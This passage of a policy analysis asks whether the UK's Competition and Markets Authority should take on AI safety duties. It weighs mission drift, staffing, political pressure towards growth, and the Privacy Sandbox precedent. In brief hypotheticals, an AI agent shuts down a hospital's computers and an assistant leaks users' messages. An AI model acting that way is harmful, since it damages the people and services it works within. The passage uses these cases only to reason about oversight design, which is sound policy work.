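The requirement would also bind only designated companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could independently decide to run the same published tests with little antitrust risk, but they would be free to stop when a rival pulled ahead. The CMA almost certainly cannot require a pause, so the requirement would give no legal protection to the form of cooperation that most needs it.

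## Would a safety role distort the competition authority's work?

Enforcing a duty to publish test results would probably change the CMA's work very little, but judging whether models are dangerous would change it a great deal, because the team that runs the digital markets regime has only about 60 people and ministers have told the CMA to concentrate on growth. At least at first, the CMA would be more likely to neglect the safety work than to let it displace competition work. Competition work would suffer more if a serious accident led people to judge the CMA mainly on safety.

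### Four versions of the worry

People who warn of mission drift, or movement away from an agency's original purpose, can mean quite different things:

- The CMA may lack the expertise. Its economists and lawyers could miss a real biological danger, or make a company run expensive tests that show nothing.
- Its priorities may conflict. An engineer who spends a month on model safety cannot spend that month on app-store fees.
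- It may become less accountable. A CMA that had done little about Google's market power could tell MPs that it had been busy with safety, and MPs would struggle to say whether that was a good enough reason.
- It may lose legitimacy. One unpopular safety decision could lead ministers or Parliament to cut back all the CMA's powers, including those it needs for competition.

### What economic theory predicts

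In 1952 the economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. Suppose a choice screen admits only AI assistants that pass an entry test, and the CMA can set the test's strictness from 0 to 10. If competition is strongest at 3 and users are most secure at 8, no single setting achieves both. With a second instrument, such as a security duty on Google's own assistant and a separate law for other companies' assistants, the CMA could leave the entry test at 3.

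Under Tinbergen's rule, one authority can pursue two goals if it has a separate instrument for each. The CMA could meet this condition because it can impose several conduct requirements on the same company. The rule is therefore a reason not to add safety conditions to a competition remedy, but it does not show that the CMA should have no safety role.

The second part of *The Economics of Career Concerns*, published by Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole in 1999, offers a less reassuring theory about the people inside agencies. Officials seldom earn large bonuses for good results, but they care about their reputations, which affect promotion and their next job. Outsiders infer an official's talent from results that also depend on effort and luck.

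In a simple version of the model, each result is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and talent and luck vary equally. If the official has one task, outsiders credit half of any unexpectedly good result to talent. If the official has two tasks, outsiders give each result a weight of only a third, because they can also judge talent from the other result. Extra effort on either task then does less for the official's reputation, so total effort falls. A vague mission reduces effort further, because outsiders do not know which results to look at.

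When an employer rewards measurable results, staff shift their effort towards those results and away from work that is hard to measure (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991). This helps to predict where the remaining effort goes.

The CMA's best-known measure of its own performance is the money it saves consumers. It estimates that this averaged £3.3 billion a year over the three years to March 2026, or £24.70 for every £1 it cost, against a target of £10. The calculation covers competition enforcement, consumer protection, mergers, and market studies and investigations, but has no separate line even for the digital markets regime. A safety duty would be harder still to include, because nobody can reliably estimate how much money was saved by preventing an epidemic.

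The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) accepts that this measure leans heavily towards enforcement and promises additional indicators, including how fast the CMA handles cases, how far it has reduced burdens on business, and what businesses and consumer groups think of it. A duty to test models for danger would add to a developer's burden and might not improve the developer's opinion of the CMA, so this theory predicts that ambitious officials would prefer other work.

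The prediction depends on which part of the CMA's work outsiders are watching. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, MPs and journalists would ask what the CMA had done about safety, and for some months staff would have good reason to put their competition cases aside.

### Evidence from other agencies

Britain's financial regulators are a recent test of what happens when Parliament gives a regulator an extra goal. Since August 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority have had a secondary objective to support the UK's international competitiveness and growth, ranked behind main objectives such as protecting consumers and keeping banks sound.

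The new objective has had some effect. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed new bank capital rules by a year, citing competitiveness and growth as well as uncertainty about American plans. Two months later the Financial Conduct Authority dropped a plan to name more of the companies it was investigating. Critics had said the plan would make London less attractive. Even so, a House of Lords committee complained in June that the regulators' risk-averse culture was still holding back growth.

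It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the secondary growth objective, because ministers were also pressing both regulators about growth. From my reading of the theory, I would have expected the regulators to neglect a secondary goal. They did not, most likely because ministers kept asking about it. A secondary safety objective at the CMA would need similar backing, and current ministers would also be asking the CMA about growth.

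The US Federal Trade Commission has handled both competition and consumer protection since 1938. Its competition and consumer protection bureaus share a bureau of economics, and lawyers in one can learn from cases in the other. This arrangement has lasted, which suggests that having two missions need not ruin an agency.

But the FTC also provides the best evidence for the worry about legitimacy. After it proposed limits on television advertising to children, Congress restricted its rulemaking and, in 1980, let its funding lapse. The FTC closed for a day, which stopped its antitrust work too. Congress had other complaints about the FTC at the time, so the advertising proposal was not the only cause, but a dispute over the agency's consumer protection work put its antitrust work at risk.

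David Hyman and William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, have studied competition agencies with several jobs and stress that it matters how well those jobs fit together. Consumer protection fits closely with competition, since both concern how companies treat customers. Requiring a developer to publish its assistant's error rate fits fairly well for the same reason, but deciding whether a model gives too much help with a pathogen hardly fits at all.

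Competition lawyers have had a version of this argument for decades. Robert Bork, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that antitrust law should serve only consumer welfare, partly because a judge with several aims can justify almost any result. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, replied in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that a focus on short-term prices had made authorities miss how a dominant platform can gain power. Bork was concerned with accountability, while Khan's point is closer to the measurement problem, since an authority that looks only at prices will overlook anything they don't reflect. But Khan was still writing about harm from market power, so her argument gives little support for using competition law against dangers unrelated to market power.

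In merger control, Britain separates decisions about competition from decisions about other public interests. Until 2003, the authorities judged mergers against a broad public interest test. Now they judge the effect on competition, and ministers can intervene on a few listed grounds. In 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, reported that Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS raised serious competition concerns. Ministers approved it anyway to protect the financial system. It was clear that the OFT had judged the effect on competition and that ministers had decided financial stability mattered more. A competition authority that weighed market power against catastrophic risk by itself would lose that clarity.

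### The push for growth

The CMA has long treated competition harms from AI as different from safety risks. As Linklaters records, the CMA told the government in 2022 that competition harms may be less immediate than risks to health and safety, but can affect many people over a long time. It wanted AI regulation to take more account of these slow, structural risks. It also saw a possible role for regulators in auditing important AI systems.

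By late 2024 the UK competition authority had shifted its emphasis towards growth. In *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI*, its chief executive, Cardell (2024), warned that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation, and gave this as a reason for guiding AI markets with published principles.

On 24 December 2024 ministers wrote to regulators about supporting growth. On 13 January 2025 the CMA's chair and chief executive promised their full support in a *Response to correspondence from government* (Bokkerink and Cardell, 2025). Eight days later the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left the post. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* says that many people believe the government forced him to resign because it thought the CMA had become too interventionist.

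His replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, who became permanent chair in February 2026 for a five-year term. According to openDemocracy's *Nothing to see here*, the chair of the committee that questioned him thought his past could create a conflict of interest. Macfarlanes reports that Gurr has since withdrawn from any decision on whether to open an SMS investigation into Amazon. That might not remove the concern in AI cases, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

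The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority*, issued in May 2025, asks the CMA to favour "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" wherever it has discretion. It also asks the CMA to take particular care with emerging technologies, support the government's AI action plan, and avoid duplicating the work of foreign regulators when that work already deals with a problem in the UK, but it does not mention AI safety.

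Under the steer, the CMA should also use the digital markets regime independently. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) calls its operational independence "foundational", though it adds that government priorities matter. But the CMA chooses which cases to open, and a case about AI safety would be hard to present as a way to attract investment. The CMA could also cite the EU's AI Act as a reason to leave the problem to the EU.

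The steer stayed in place after the prime minister who issued it left office. Menon (2026), in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*, reports that Jonathan Reynolds decided to keep it after returning as business secretary. The government does not appear to have issued a new steer by early December, and Macfarlanes notes that ministers generally issue only one in each Parliament.

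These events are a problem for anyone who wants the CMA to protect the public from AI. Ministers changed the CMA's direction within months without amending the law, and a government worried about losing access to American models could discourage safety work in the same way. The planned Competition Reform Bill would also give more weight to the CMA's board, whose chair ministers appoint. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* explains that independent panel members would no longer decide in-depth merger cases and market investigations, and that the board would be more accountable for those decisions. The bill's summary covers mergers and markets, not conduct requirements.

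### Staff and money

The CMA's budget for 2026–27 is £130.4 million for running costs and £8.5 million for capital spending. Its workforce shrank from the equivalent of 1,145 full-time employees in November 2024 to 988 a year later, after the CMA offered staff voluntary exits (Menon, 2026, *Workforce at UK CMA shrinks 14% amid exit program*). By July 2026 the CMA (2026) counted 957, about a sixth fewer than in November 2024.

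The Digital Markets Unit would handle any safety requirement. Macfarlanes reports that the CMA had meant to give the unit 200 dedicated staff, but a freedom of information request showed that it had 62, down 16% since the regime began. Those staff must deal with Google, Apple and now Microsoft. Moving 12 of them to AI safety would take almost a fifth of the unit.

The levy on designated companies could pay for some new staff. Recruiting them would be harder, because the CMA would be competing with both AISI and the AI companies for the same specialists. A duty to publish test results would be much cheaper to supervise, since staff would mainly check that companies had published the documents and covered the required tests.

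The CMA also has many other responsibilities. Its annual report lists nine functions, including mergers, consumer protection and advice on public subsidies. When conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026, the CMA quickly began a study of heating oil and increased its monitoring of petrol prices. That response was sensible, but urgent work like this can easily take up staff time, and safety work with no deadline would be easy to postpone.

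### Too much discretion or too little action?

Before the CMA had used any of its new powers, some critics thought they gave it too much freedom. In *Digital Overload* (2023), a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, Dirk Auer, Matthew Lesh and Lazar Radic criticised the bill that became the DMCC Act for letting the CMA choose which companies to regulate, write their rules and then enforce them, with limited review by the courts. Parliament later tightened the proportionality requirement and allowed full appeals against fines.

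A safety role would strengthen the objection that the CMA has too much discretion. People can argue about whether Google ranks a website fairly, but they can compare its ranking with those of similar websites. "Too dangerous to release" is a much more open-ended standard, and a developer that disagreed with the CMA's judgement could lose months of sales. The objection is weaker against a duty to publish specified results, because the CMA would have little to decide once the duty was in force.

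Other critics think the CMA is too timid. *Bottleneck Britain*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, describes the Act as "flexible, robust and proportionate" and blames senior politicians for failing to support it. It recommends a new steer that treats bold enforcement as good for growth. The government replied that it backs the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary" (Lawson 2026, *CMA*).

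MPs on the Business and Trade Committee had similar concerns when they approved Gurr's appointment. They thought the CMA had been cautious with its digital powers, and asked ministers to make clear that they expected the CMA to use those powers rigorously. A common complaint is that the CMA accepted informal commitments from Apple and Google over their app stores when it could have imposed binding requirements. Gurr argued that commitments were quicker and that the CMA could still take stronger measures if they failed.

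The record so far fits the second group better. In almost two years the CMA has imposed three conduct requirements, all on one company, with a third of the planned staff. This suggests that the immediate effect of a safety role would be to reduce the competition work of a team that has barely begun. The first group could still be right, because its complaint was about what the law allows, and a future chair could be bolder.

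### What happened with Google's Privacy Sandbox

The CMA has already supervised a technical project that involved both competition and privacy. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. Third-party cookies are small files that a site other than the one a person is visiting stores in their browser. They usually belong to advertising companies, which use them to track people across websites.

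This seemed likely to improve privacy, but Google's advertising rivals depended on the cookies. The CMA feared Google would cut off its rivals' data while keeping its own, and would design the new tools to favour its own advertising business. It also feared Chrome users would have too little choice about how Google used their data for advertising.

In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google under ordinary competition law (CMA, 2022). Google agreed to consult other companies, treat rivals fairly in designing the tools to replace third-party cookies, limit its own use of data once the cookies were gone, and report on its compliance. It also agreed to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could raise any remaining concerns. The CMA could delay this major product change only because the change itself was the suspected abuse of competition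 law, and releasing a dangerous model would not normally be one.

The work was divided sensibly. The CMA dealt with competition, while the ICO, the data protection regulator, took part in the design process and considered privacy. An independent trustee and a technical expert helped monitor Google. The CMA also assessed test results, which showed that publishers would earn much less from advertising with the new tools than with cookies.

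In July 2024 Google said it would keep the cookies after all and ask users whether to restrict them. AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month* reports that the ICO was unhappy. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt as well, and soon afterwards asked the CMA to end the commitments.

All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation objected to releasing Google from its commitments. Some feared that Google would revive its plans once the CMA's oversight ended. The CMA still released Google on 17 October 2025, reasoning that its concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies and that speculation about future changes was not evidence (CMA (2025)). Google announced the same day that it was retiring several of the new tools.

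The case is encouraging on mission drift. For more than three and a half years the CMA worked on a subject that raised many privacy questions, but it left those largely to the ICO and stopped when it no longer had its own legal reason to act. It also seems to have achieved its competition aim, since rivals kept their access to the data.

It was a disappointment for privacy, because the cookies are still in Chrome. Suppose the CMA made Google meet a security standard before its AI agent could work with rival services, and Google then withdrew the feature that had raised the competition concern. The CMA would have to consider dropping the requirement, even if the agent still leaked people's messages in other ways. The ICO kept its own legal powers over cookies when the commitments ended, but AISI would have no legal powers of its own.

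### How to limit the drift

The Privacy Sandbox suggests one safeguard, which is to have a specialist body set the standard and the CMA enforce it. AISI could specify ten tests and a format for the results, and the CMA could check that a designated developer had published them within two weeks of a release. This would address most of the worry about expertise.

If AISI set the standard, the CMA would still have to satisfy itself that the requirement was proportionate and defend it before the Tribunal. Secrecy rules would also limit which confidential results the CMA could show AISI. Checking whether a company has published ten results takes little expertise, but if the standard required "adequate safeguards", the CMA would again have to judge biological risk.

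Parliament could also give the CMA a narrow written mandate. It might list the permitted safety duties, rank them below competition, and bar the CMA from deciding whether a model is safe. A separate budget and annual report would make it harder for the CMA to use one job as an excuse for failing at the other. The CMA could adopt some of these limits itself, but the next chair could drop them, and a policy statement would not exempt it from the rule against using its powers for an improper purpose.

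The financial regulators' experience shows that ranking the duties would not settle how much attention each received. Parliament might need to give the safety work its own performance measure, such as the share of new models for which developers published complete results on time. But even that would measure paperwork, so a developer could score 100% while its models became more dangerous.

A sunset date would make the safety mandate expire after, say, three years unless Parliament renewed it. MPs would have to look at what the CMA had achieved, and the arrangement could not become permanent by default. Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments had a similar limit of six years. But specialists may not want a job that could soon disappear, and a developer might try to delay compliance until the mandate expired. Parliament could reduce both problems by transferring the duties and staff to a new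 AI regulator, if it had created one by then.

The worry about legitimacy is harder to deal with. If a model caused a disaster after its developer had published every required test, newspapers would still ask why the CMA had let it through. The CMA could prepare for that by stating, each time it checks a developer's publication, that it has not approved the model.
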